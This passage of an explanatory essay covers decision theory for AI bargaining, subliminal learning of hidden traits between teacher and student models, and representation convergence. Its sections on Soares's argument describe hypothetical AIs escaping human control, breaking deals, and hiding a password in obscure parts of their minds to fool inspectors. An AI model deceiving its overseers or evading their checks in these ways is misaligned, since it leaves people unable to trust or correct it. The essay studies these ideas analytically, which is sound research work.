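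The payoffs are the same as in the money game, but the player leaves Box A instead of paying a dollar. If the AI is right with probability a whichever option I take, then c is 2a − 1, and an evidential reasoner does better by leaving Box A when a is above 2/3. Participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, which makes c about 0.24. At that accuracy, taking only Box B has an expected value of $1.86, against $2.14 for taking both.

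Some people no doubt put the accuracy above 67%, which made leaving the dollar a reasonable evidential choice for them. But people who left it and people who took it had similar beliefs about the AI's accuracy, so this kind of calculation can't explain most of the difference in their choices. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in whether they treated their actual choice as tied to the one the AI had predicted. If so, people used different decision procedures even when they faced the same AI and gave the same estimate of its accuracy.

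In a third study, which used everyday scenarios such as a job interview, people were more likely to choose the equivalent of one box when either an AI or a human expert had predicted their choice. They did so in 26.7% of cases with an AI, 36.6% with a human expert, and 10.6% with no prediction. In a fourth study, some participants played five rounds against an AI that always predicted they would take both boxes, so taking only Box B always earned them nothing. In the last round, 30.6% still took only Box B.

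These people acted as if their c was higher than the evidence justified, and the people who projected their own preferences onto GPT-4o may have done the same. But unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, a model in the money game doesn't automatically reward a particular choice. Even if the model predicted perfectly that I would pay, it would still have to decide whether to pay me, and a causal reasoner in its place would keep its dollar.

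## A student network that copies its teacher's outputs

A model can copy people's choices without copying whatever produced them, but in one setting researchers have shown that imitation transfers more than the outputs themselves. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model can acquire another model's preference for owls by training on lists of numbers that the other model generated, an effect they called subliminal learning.

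### Numbers that carry a preference

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which one model, the teacher, writes lists of numbers and another, the student, trains on them. The researchers give the teacher a standing instruction that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They have it continue lists of three-digit numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550", and discard any answer that contains anything else. Then they train the student, a fresh copy of the same base model, to produce the remaining answers. The student never sees the instruction about cats. Finally, they ask the student for its favourite animal in many wordings.

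Training on numbers might change a model's favourite animal whichever teacher produced them, so the experiment also needs a control student trained on numbers from a teacher with no special instruction. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment with the open model Qwen2.5-7B and collected 2,000 answers in each condition. Before training, the model chose cats in 3.1% of its answers. After training, the control student chose them in 2.9%, and the student of the cat-loving teacher chose them in 91.1%.

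Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models, and when the teacher's outputs were code or written reasoning as well as numbers. But the effect is unreliable. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that instructing the teacher produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models, and failed to transfer a more complex bias, "AI is superior to humans". In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when given the same prompt, but in only 13% with no prompt, not far above the original 9%.

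The training method matters too. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on the same 25,800 sequences. A student trained by adjusting only a very small set of added weights, like those that turned Llama into Centaur, named cats 87% of the time, while one trained by adjusting all its weights did so 3% of the time. Feng and colleagues found that adjusting all the weights can also produce subliminal learning but needs far more data, whereas Nief and colleagues had concluded that the effect is an artefact of such added weights.

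The student's internal states change along with its answers. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal states with and without the instruction about the animal. The average difference is a steering vector, a direction that one can add to the states of a model without the instruction. Training on the numbers shifted the student's states in nearly the same direction. Adding this shift to a copy that had not been trained on the numbers made it express the preference more often, and undoing the shift in the student removed over half of the effect. So the student had acquired part of what produced the teacher's preference, though its training data contained only numbers.

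### Reading digits after training on noise

Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026) ran this experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The network has ten outputs, one for each digit, and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher and student start with identical random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what a network does. The teacher trains on 50,000 labelled images, using only the ten digit outputs. Its spare outputs also change because they depend on the same earlier layers.

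The student trains only on images of random noise, learning to match the teacher's three spare outputs. When Kitkana and Arora tested it on real digits, it got 55% right on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

Li and colleagues used a similar network to find out what the effect depends on.

| Student | Digits read correctly |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.2% |
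| Different starting weights | 9.5% |
| No training | 8.4% |
| Same start, training only the spare outputs' own weights | 8.4% |
| Same start, training only the earlier layers | 73.1% |

The student learns to recognize digits only if it starts with the same initial weights as the teacher and training can change the layers that the two sets of outputs share.

### Why a shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher takes a small training step on some task. If the student then takes a small enough step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, it doesn't move away from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's own loss (the error score that the teacher's training was reducing). Usually it moves closer.

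The reason takes only a few lines. Let g be the gradient of the teacher's loss at the shared starting weights, meaning the direction in which that loss rises fastest. The teacher steps the opposite way, by Δ = −εg, where ε is a small positive number. Let J be the table (strictly, the matrix) of how much each output that the student copies changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. A student that reduces the squared difference moves its weights by

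δ = ηJᵀJΔ = −ηε JᵀJg,

where η is the small size of its step. This changes the teacher's loss by about

g·δ = −ηε |Jg|².

A square can't be negative, so to this approximation the loss can't rise. It falls unless Jg is zero, which would mean that the teacher's step had not changed the outputs the student copies.

The square appears because J is used twice, first to turn the teacher's weight change into an output change, and then to turn the difference in outputs back into a weight change. If the student started from different weights, the second table would be different, and the result could have either sign.

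In a toy model with two weights, a and b, the number output is a + b and the cat output is a. The teacher and student both start with both weights at 0. The teacher's training raises a to 0.1, so its number output becomes 0.1. The student can match this by raising either weight, and since both affect the number output equally, training raises each to 0.05. Its cat output is now 0.05 too, although the student was trained only on the number output. Another student with the same number output but a cat output of −a would copy the number just as well, but its cat output would fall to −0.05. In a real network, the starting weights largely determine how training on one output changes the others.

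### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem covers a single small step, but real training takes thousands. Zhang and Chen (2026) point out in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* that nothing guarantees the same result for later steps, because J changes as the weights move. Kitkana and Arora therefore measured each step of the digit experiment. About 78% of the student's steps pointed at least slightly towards better digit reading, but the average alignment was tiny (0.0075, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). When they removed this component from each step, the student matched the spare outputs as well as before but read only 10% of the digits correctly, which showed that its ability had come from very small improvements added up over many steps.

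The theorem doesn't strictly cover the teacher given the instruction about cats either, because an instruction doesn't change the teacher's weights. The steering vector explains that case better, because the instruction acts roughly like a fixed addition to the teacher's internal states, and the student learns weights that make a similar addition.

A shared start isn't always enough, either. Zhang and Chen trained networks to recognize both digits and clothes, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The students started from the same trained weights and copied only the teacher's digit outputs. A narrow network of the simplest kind confused the clothes about 41% as often as its teacher did. Two small convolutional networks, which look for local patterns in an image, hardly picked up the confusion. In the proof's terms, Jg was close to zero for the part of the teacher's change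 that mattered.

The theorem also doesn't cover how the student does the teacher's task. In *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) found that students picked up some of a teacher's wording from unrelated numbers, but they caution that this doesn't show that the teacher's reasoning was transferred.

### Different starting points

Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher's preferences largely failed to transfer through numbers when the student came from a different base model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains this by treating the teacher as something like a random scrambler that turns preferences into numbers, which only a student with the same scrambler can trace back.

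The same seems to hold for some skills. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was good at counting letters answered ordinary instructions. A student from the same base model, trained on those answers, counted letters with up to 59.8% accuracy, compared with about 27% for the base model. A different model, Nemotron, got 9.5% right after training on such answers, while its control got 9.3%.

A student can pick up its teacher's preferences without sharing its starting weights, but the effect is usually much weaker. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small language models and counted how often a student preferred its teacher's favorite animal more strongly than every control student did. This happened in 97% of trials when teacher and student came from the same model, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points. When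 they had different starting weights and saw their training text in a different order, it happened in 19% of trials, with a typical gain of 0.8 points. Between models of different design, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points.

Tang and colleagues got more reliable transfer between different models when they trained the student on the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word. These probabilities can reveal the preference directly, since a teacher with a preference for bears gives "bear" a higher probability even where the word doesn't appear in the text. When they hid the animal names from a student of a different size, the transfer almost disappeared.

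### When the teacher is a person

The theorem doesn't apply when a language model imitates a person. Its proof assumes that teacher and student started from the same weights, but a brain and a language model have no weights in common, so we can't even subtract one from the other to measure how far apart they are. If a model learns to reproduce what I write, the theorem therefore gives no reason to expect it to become more like me in ways my writing doesn't show. The exceptions that Tang and colleagues found tell us little about this case, because in each of them both teacher and student were language models that divide text into words in much the same way. A person's writing also gives the model only the words they chose, without the probabilities of all the words they might have written.

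A model can still learn from unintended hints. Feng and colleagues describe a related effect called phantom transfer, in which a teacher that likes something, such as the United Kingdom, answers ordinary questions. Researchers remove every answer that seems to refer to it, yet students from other model families can acquire the liking from the remaining answers. Later work attributes this to faint traces in the wording, which human readers can often find. A generous person's emails might contain similar traces, and a model trained on them might become more generous. Its generosity would then depend partly on the writer's, but it could learn to be generous without learning how the writer decides when to pay.

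Two copies of one model already compute the same function, so the theorem becomes relevant only once a developer has trained them differently. Suppose a company trains one copy to pay in the money game only when c is above 1/3, then trains the other on the first copy's answers to programming questions. The second copy may then play slightly more like the first, even though its training never mentioned money. Nobody knows how large this shift would be. A rule for deciding when to cooperate is much more complex than a favourite animal or letter counting, and the failure with "AI is superior to humans" suggests that complexity matters. One could test whether the rule had transferred by varying c and checking whether the second copy's payments change with it, since a copy that had merely become more generous would pay at any value. Even if they did, this training would make the student depend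 on the teacher, but not the reverse.

### Whether different systems learn the same representations

Two systems might also come to resemble each other without any copying, because they learn about the same world. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic representation hypothesis. A representation is the list of numbers a network uses to encode an input, such as a picture or a sentence. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that, under this hypothesis, larger and better models converge on a representation that reflects the structure of the world, even if they differ in design and in the kind of data they learn from. If brains do too, a person and a language model might have much in common internally, and the match between Centaur and brain scans would be less surprising.

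Researchers can use pictures and their captions to test whether a vision model and a language model represent things similarly. For each picture, they find the other pictures that the vision model represents most similarly, and for each caption, the other captions that the language model represents most similarly. If the picture of an owl is close to those of a hawk and an eagle, and the captions show the same pattern, the two models agree about the owl's neighbours. Huh and colleagues found that this agreement grows as models become more capable. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but notes that nobody agrees on what the models are converging to.

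Some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Larger models have more layers, so comparing every pair of layers and reporting the best match produces a higher score by chance. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items to measure how much similarity arises by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the correction largely removed the growth in measures that compare the overall arrangement of the items, but agreement about near neighbours still grew with model size. In *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Shi, Han and colleagues reply that the correction can remove the overall trend because of how it treats the best match across layers. Wider convergence therefore remains an open question, though capable models do seem to agree increasingly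 about which things are alike.

Two networks can have the same distances between their internal states for different inputs and still make opposite choices. To the extent that the instruction to love cats works as a steering vector, it adds the same amount to the model's internal state whatever the input, which leaves those distances unchanged. Comparing distances at the layer where the addition happens would therefore show no difference between the cat-loving teacher and the ordinary model. Yet in Li and colleagues' experiment, the teacher named cats about 90% of the time and the ordinary model about 3%. Similarly, reversing the last step of a network that decides whether to pay would make it refuse whenever it would have paid, without changing its representation of the game.

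*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that similarity isn't enough, and that one must examine what a representation does in the whole system. In the money game, a person and a model might both represent "a player who reasons as I do" as close to "my twin" and far from "a stranger who tosses a coin". This would help both follow the argument for paying, but one could accept it and the other reject it. Learning about the world pushes both towards the same view of owls and hawks, but the dilemma, unlike a sum, may have no correct answer for both to learn.

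## A one-shot bargain between a person and an AI trained on human text

So far only a dollar has been at stake, but some people who know decision theory hope the same argument applies when the stakes are much higher. Suppose an AI escapes human control and can do as it likes with the stars. They reason that agents that reason well cooperate with each other in one-shot dilemmas, so perhaps the AI will leave people a few stars.

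*Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (Soares, 2022, with parts by Yudkowsky) argues that this hope rests on a mistake. The essay is about logical decision theories, the family that includes FDT, and an AI that wants only paperclips, the usual example of an AI with a goal nobody intended. Such an AI cooperates with a similar reasoner because it gets more paperclips that way, not because it has a general fondness for cooperating. Soares imagines someone who puts $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in another without trying to predict anything. A functional reasoner takes both boxes, and it also defects against a rock with "cooperate" written on it.

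It might cooperate with the rock if its other opponents were unusual, for instance if one opponent in ten was a rock and the rest cooperated only with players who cooperated with both them and rocks. Soares doubts that the universe contains many agents who would punish an AI for taking advantage of humans.

### When a person holds the key

Suppose the AI is locked in a computer and a person has the only key. (Soares thinks a real superintelligence would hack its way past the person, but sets this aside for the sake of argument.) The person would like to let it out in return for half the universe. They can't tell whether it would keep the bargain, but they put the chance at 50%. Letting it out is then worth a quarter of the universe on average, which is more than they expect from the next laboratory's AI, so they let it out.

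Soares thinks this person has already lost, because many treacherous AIs would look the same to them as an honest one, and they would release those too by the same reasoning. An AI that plans to keep everything therefore gets out just as often as an honest one and makes twice as many paperclips.

To put this in symbols, let r be the probability that the person releases the AI if it would hand over a share s of the universe, and t the probability that they release it if it would keep everything. The AI can expect (1 − s)r from sharing and t from keeping everything, so sharing is better only if

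t < (1 − s)r.

A person who wants half the universe must release traitors less than half as often as honest AIs, but one who wants a single star needs to release traitors only very slightly less often, which sounds easy. One reader of the essay thinks Soares's arguments work for large shares but not for tiny ones, between a millionth and a trillionth of the AI's resources.

Soares replies that people's general skill at judging AIs doesn't matter, because the AI can look back at how this person examined its code and judge whether they would have noticed if it had been planning the opposite. One star is such a small part of the reachable universe that the AI would need evidence equivalent to about 75 coin tosses, or odds of roughly 4 × 10²² to one, before keeping the star became the better choice. Soares thinks a superintelligence could be that confident, for example after seeing that the person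 never looked at the relevant part of its mind.

The AI could even arrange its mind to make this likely. Soares imagines an AI with a password hidden in a part of its mind too obscure for people to read. The AI cooperates with any mind that can find the password and betrays the rest. He argues that a person who understood an AI well enough to rule this out could probably build one that wanted to help them, and so would not need the bargain.

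This argument assumes that the AI follows functional decision theory. An AI that follows evidential decision theory already knows, once it has left the computer, that the person released it, so its c is 0. It therefore keeps everything, however good the person's judgement was, like the evidential reasoner who sees the million in the transparent box. The person could bargain with this AI only if it bound itself before learning their decision.

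### Can people take part at all?

In the comments on Soares's essay, Wei Dai, an early writer on these decision theories, argued that Yudkowsky had helped create the hope the essay attacks. Dai had once described a game in which some rounds are private and only clever players can work out which. If clever players defect in the private rounds, the others will expect it, and the clever players may end up worse off. Yudkowsky answered at the time that really clever players would foresee this and cooperate in private too. Dai takes that reply to imply that a person can cooperate with an AI that reasons this way, and even that people who couldn't align an AI should build it anyway and expect it to treat them well.

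Yudkowsky replied that the less clever players in that discussion were supposed to be much cleverer than people. They couldn't work out which rounds were private, but could otherwise simulate the clever players faithfully. Dai then quoted another of Yudkowsky's old comments, about a game between Dai himself and a clever player. But that comment also says that the clever player won't cooperate with someone who predicts it wrongly, because that person's choice doesn't depend on what the player actually computes.

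Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that building an AI isn't like these dilemmas, because people can't make their choice depend on the AI's. He said that at present they will build it or not regardless of how it would treat them, which puts them in the position of the rock. Dai pointed out that players in the Prisoner's Dilemma aren't supposed to be able to respond to each other's choices, which is why the prisoners are in separate cells. Habryka answered that a prisoner still has to know something about who is in the other cell.

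Dai is right about the definition. Psychological twins can cooperate without checking on each other, but players who reason differently need some other connection, such as the ability to read each other's source code. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* draws a similar contrast. In most proposals for trade without contact, each side wants to verify that the other is cooperating, but in evidential cooperation neither side does.

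Soares and Habryka mostly show that people can't verify what an AI will do. Their arguments are weaker against an AI that reaches its decision by the same steps as the person with the key, and training on human text is the most obvious way to get such an AI. But a model trained this way that only imitates human outputs would have no functional reason to keep its side of the bargain.

### Acts that don't look alike

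In the money game, both players can pay, so it is obvious which of the model's acts corresponds to mine. The correspondence is much less obvious when I am building the model. I might give it more freedom, or preserve it instead of deleting it, but it can't do either for me. Its half of the bargain might be to share resources that it will control years from now.

Finnveden handles this by describing both acts more abstractly. Each party looks for a joint plan that gives everyone something to do, and asks whether it can expect to do better by following this method than by pursuing its own goals. That depends on how much more likely the others are to follow the method if it does. The plan should also be fair and easy for each party to find on its own. My act and the model's are then both "do my part of the plan found by this method", even if my part is to keep a backup and its part is to give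 away a star.

In Finnveden's example, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can give Alice any amount, dollar for dollar. Each thinks that following the method makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. Alice expects to gain if Bob gives more than $2, and Bob expects to gain if he gives less than $2.50. At $2.33, each has an expected gain of about 17 cents, so that amount is a natural choice for both.

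Describing an act abstractly makes it easier to find a matching act but harder to tell what anyone will do. Suppose I resolve on Monday to help agents with other goals, and on Friday I get a chance to help one, but only by giving up a lot. My resolution may be evidence that others have made similar ones. But on Friday I know exactly what I would give up by keeping mine, so keeping it is evidence mainly about others who would have to give up a similar amount. The difference between the two situations could be enormous for an AI that makes its resolution in training and has to keep it after becoming far more capable.

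The AI might also rewrite itself in the meantime. Finnveden argues in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* that an evidential reasoner would choose to become an agent that ignores any new correlations. The new agent would still look for evidence about whose choices were correlated with its predecessor's decision to rewrite itself, and would try to benefit them. It would not try to benefit someone who came to resemble the AI only after the rewrite.

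Finnveden also gives a game between two AIs and a person in which the method fails because the AIs would rather leave the person out. Each AI has a button that takes $1 from itself and $1 from the person and gives the other AI $3. The person has a button that costs them $1 and gives each AI $1. Any player can also give money away.

| | Each AI | The person |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody presses | $0 | $0 |
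| Only the AIs press | +$2 | −$2 |
| All three press | +$3 | −$3 |

The method is supposed to find a plan that leaves everyone better off than if nobody pressed. But the AIs can get $2 each without the person. To match that and leave the person with no loss, the three would need $4 between them, and they have only $3, so the AIs will prefer a plan that excludes the person. The person may do best by pressing the button as evidence that the AIs will give some money back, and losing perhaps $1.50 instead of $2.

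Soares similarly worries that the locked AI could make its deal with the next laboratory's AI instead of with the person. A reader of the essay gives an example in which the first AI wants paperclips, the second wants staples, and the person demands half the universe. If the first AI refuses, the person releases the second, which repays the first by making three-quarters of the universe into paperclips and the rest into staples. Both AIs do better than if the first had accepted the person's terms.

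### How much influence a deal needs

When only two parties are involved, Finnveden derives an exact condition for a deal. Suppose a plan costs the person l₁ and brings them g₁ if the AI does its part. It costs the AI l₂ and brings it g₂ if the person does theirs. Let c₁ be the person's correlational influence on the AI, as the person sees it, and c₂ the AI's influence on the person, as the AI sees it. Both expect to gain if

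c₁g₁ > l₁ and c₂g₂ > l₂.

If one of these fails, the parties may be able to rescue the deal by changing its terms. Let the AI multiply its help by some number k, so that the person receives kg₁ and the AI pays kl₂. The person now gains if k is above l₁/(c₁g₁), and the AI gains if k is below c₂g₂/l₂. Some k satisfies both exactly when the lower limit is smaller than the upper one, which is to say when

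c₁ × c₂ × (g₁/l₁) × (g₂/l₂) > 1.

So a deal exists when the product of the two influences and the two benefit-to-cost ratios is greater than 1. Since each side's benefit is divided by its own cost, it doesn't matter if the person counts in dollars and the AI in paperclips.

Suppose both ratios are 5, so that each side would receive five times what it gives up.

| | Both put c at 0.5 | The person says 0.3, the AI says 0.02 |
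|---|---|---|
| Product | 6.25 | 0.15 |
| The person needs k above | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| The AI needs k below | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Is there a deal? | yes | no |

In the second case, the AI might give a low number because it knows how its developers trained it. Perhaps a late stage of training settled how it treats such offers, so a person's choice has almost no bearing on the AI's choice. The person doesn't know this and would still be happy with the original terms. With these values of c, the product of the two ratios would have to exceed 167, which would take a ratio of about 13 on each side.

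The person would be unlikely to keep their value of 0.3 either if they learned that the AI had put its own c at 0.02 and would therefore turn down the deal. They would no longer expect their own cooperation to make any difference. Finnveden's calculation assumes that each side knows the other's numbers, and that each knows that the other knows.

We can restate Soares's argument about the star using the AI's half of the condition. An AI that gives up one star in return for its freedom gains about 4 × 10²² times what it gives up. Let c₂ be the probability that the person's decision really depended on what the AI would do. If the AI can get c₂ below one in 4 × 10²², the product c₂g₂/l₂ is below 1 and the AI keeps the star. Anyone who hopes for a small gift from a superintelligence therefore has to argue that it would stay uncertain enough to keep c₂ above that threshold.

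### A belief that nothing corrects

The person and the AI can't settle whether c is 0.3 or 0.02 by recalculating, as two people who disagree about 6288 + 1048 could. To check my estimate of c, I would need to know what the model does if I pay and what it does if I refuse, but I will only do one of these. If I pay and the model pays, I still don't know what it would have done if I had refused.

Records of other games help somewhat. If a thousand people have played this model, I can compare how often it paid the players who paid and how often it paid the players who refused. But c depends on everything I know, including my reasons, what I read beforehand and what I know about the model. The more of this I take into account, the fewer past players resemble me. Two intelligent players could agree about every recorded game and still give different values of c for the next one, because they generalize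 from the records differently.

This kind of mistake can last indefinitely. Suppose I would pay if I thought the model's choice was tied to mine, but I believe it isn't, so I always refuse. The model, which would have paid if I had, also refuses. We both get nothing, and I never see any evidence that I was wrong.

I could occasionally pay against my better judgement to see what happens, but a one-shot game has no later round in which to use what I learn. Talking doesn't necessarily help either. If the model writes "I will pay if you do", I have to judge how a model that writes this behaves when I pay and when I refuse, which is what we already disagreed about.

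### Do choices follow values?

Finnveden developed the condition for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the idea that if the universe is big enough to contain very many distant agents who reason as I do, I should help some of them with their goals, because doing so is evidence that they will help with mine.

In one of Finnveden's examples, Alice wants paperclips and Bob, a distant agent, wants staples. Alice can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1, while either costs Bob $6 to make. Alice can therefore give Bob six staples for the cost of one paperclip, and Bob can give Alice one paperclip for the cost of one staple. If each puts c at 0.1, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.06, and they have no deal.

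Now suppose the universe contains a huge number of agents like Alice and a huge number like Bob, and each thinks its choice makes others of its own kind 20 percentage points more likely to do the same. Alice's own factory hardly matters any more. If she makes staples, most of the cost is that other paperclip-makers probably do so too. We therefore have to divide the influence between the two groups by the influence within them:

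(0.1 × 0.1)/(0.2 × 0.2) × 6 = 1.5.

This result is above 1, so they can trade. But if Bob is an AI with many exact copies running, his influence on his own kind is close to 1 instead of 0.2. The result then falls to 0.3, and they can no longer trade.

So weak correlations can be enough, provided that agents aren't much more correlated with those who share their goals than with those who don't. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) sketches a model of decision-making in which this condition fails, and argues that it plausibly does fail. DiGiovanni concludes that ECL may give little practical guidance to people or early AIs, and probably little to superintelligences.

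Jim Buhler, in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, had reached a similar conclusion in 2023 from the origins of such ties. When two agents' decisions are linked, the likeliest reason is that they share genes, experiences or a design, much as two animals that look the same are usually related. But these things also shape what an agent values. Buhler imagines that Alice plays a Prisoner's Dilemma after lunch against herself before lunch, and then plays another against a stranger from elsewhere in the universe who also accepts the argument for cooperation. Her choice is far more likely to be tied to her earlier self's. Buhler thinks even that tie is fragile, since Alice might respond differently to the same argument if she was in another mood or heard it from someone else. (Buhler published the essay later, with a warning that parts of it needed more justification.)

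For a person and a language model, the shared origin is human writing. If that writing gave the model my way of deciding, it probably also gave the model many of my values, and a model that shares my values would help me without a bargain. I need the bargain with a model that decides as I do but has different goals. Such models may well exist, because developers can train a pretrained model to have new goals without necessarily changing how it reasons about them. But that further training may also weaken the link between its decisions and mine.

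The argument is less damaging in the money game, where "sharing values" can mean either wanting the same outcome or wanting the same thing for oneself. My psychological twin and I both want as many dollars as possible, but each of us wants them for ourselves, so we have plenty to bargain about. A model that wants dollars for itself resembles a selfish person in this respect, while one that wants paperclips doesn't.

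*Implications of ECL*, which Finnveden wrote before DiGiovanni's essay appeared, discusses whether choices follow values. Finnveden describes two groups of people who care about the far future, one hoping mainly to bring about good things and the other to prevent suffering. Each could do more to help the other. The argument for doing so is almost the same for both groups, so someone who accepts it learns something about how both will respond. But they may learn more about people very like themselves, who probably share their values. Finnveden guesses that a choice is at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people with the same ones. If the figure were exactly 10% on both sides, a deal between two large groups would work only if the two groups' ratios of gain to loss multiplied to more than 100.

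Finnveden's *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* shows how much depends on this sort of guess. In a case without AIs, suppose we already care about the goals of a random distant civilization 18% as much as our own, and our choices are a third as strongly tied to civilizations that don't share our values as to those that do. ECL then makes helping a random civilization about 2.5 times as valuable. If the ties to civilizations with other values were ten times weaker than that, as DiGiovanni's model might suggest, the multiplier would be 1.15. Finnveden describes the original numbers as terrible.

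Johannes Treutlein has suggested a wager in favour of assuming wider ties, since my choice matters more if many agents choose as I do. But a reader of Finnveden's essay points out that those additional agents might all share my values, in which case I can still act as I would have anyway.

Finnveden thinks the case for cooperating with misaligned AIs is weaker than the case for cooperating with evolved aliens, because AIs' minds and the decisions they face probably differ more from ours. This comparison covers AIs built by any species, however, and a model trained on billions of pages of human writing could well be closer to us than an alien is, though its circumstances would still be very different. Finnveden also notes that if most AIs accept evidential reasoning and most evolved creatures don't, a person who accepts it might be more closely tied to the average AI than to the average evolved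 creature. This could be true, since capable language models tend to favour evidential answers in questionnaires. But such an AI would know that few people reason this way, so its own c would be low, and the product could still be less than 1.

### Showing how alike two policies are

A person and an AI might avoid most of these disputes by measuring how alike they are. In 2023, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues studied games in which each player submits a policy. Each policy then receives a single number indicating how different the policies are, and returns an action based on it.

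In the money game, a player could submit the policy "pay if the difference is small, and refuse otherwise". If both players submit it, the difference is zero, both policies pay, and each player gets $2. If I submit "always refuse" instead, the difference is larger, so the other policy refuses too and I get nothing. As with programs that cooperate by proof, even a causal reasoner can approve of submitting the cooperative policy. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that giving the players one suitable number can support the same cooperative outcomes as letting them read each other's entire code. They also found that simple machine-learning methods could learn to cooperate this way.

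The measurement doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose both policies receive the same report, either "alike" or "different", and it is correct with probability a. If I match the other player's policy, we both pay when the report is correct, so I expect 2a dollars. If I submit "always refuse", I collect $3 when the report is wrong, so I expect 3(1 − a) dollars. Matching is better when a is above 0.6.

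The number must also reflect the differences that matter, which is much harder to achieve. If it compares the players' answers to a thousand ordinary questions, a policy that answers them all normally but refuses to pay in this game would look almost identical to an honest one and collect $3. Soares's AI with the hidden password would do well on such a test. Some models would also be easy to fool, like those that cooperated because of similarity scores based on dice.

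Another problem is that people don't submit policies. I can describe how I intend to play and answer any number of the model's test questions, but once the report comes back "alike", I can still change my mind and keep the dollar. To take part on equal terms, I would have to bind myself first, for example by handing my dollar to a program that will carry out the policy I described. The model's developers would have to bind the model too, by fixing the version that plays.

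If the model and I could both measure how closely our policies match, it wouldn't matter how the model came to resemble me or whether it reasons as I do. A lookup table could be a good partner if its entries matched my policy in the situations measured, and those situations included the game we were about to play.
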